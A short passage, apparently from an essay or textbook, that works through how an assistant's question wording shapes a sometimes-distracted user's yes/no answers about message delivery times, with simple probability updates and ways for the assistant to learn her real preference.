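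The wording of a question can matter even when Mara isn't trying to impress anyone. Suppose half the time she is distracted and says yes to whatever the assistant suggests, and otherwise she answers truthfully. If it asks "Shall I hold your messages until noon?", a yes raises p from 0.5 to only 0.67, while a no shows that she wants them at eight. If it asks "Shall I deliver your messages at eight?", a yes lowers p to 0.33. In either case a yes is enough for the assistant to go ahead, so on the mornings when she is distracted, the wording determines when she gets her messages.

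An assistant that knew about this tendency could give more weight to Mara's no than to her yes, or vary which option it suggests so that its wording doesn't always push her the same way. Her answer may also depend on the time of day. The assistant could ask her at night and again in the morning. If the answers differ, it could show her both on a quiet afternoon and ask for her reasons, much as Lang's adviser would.
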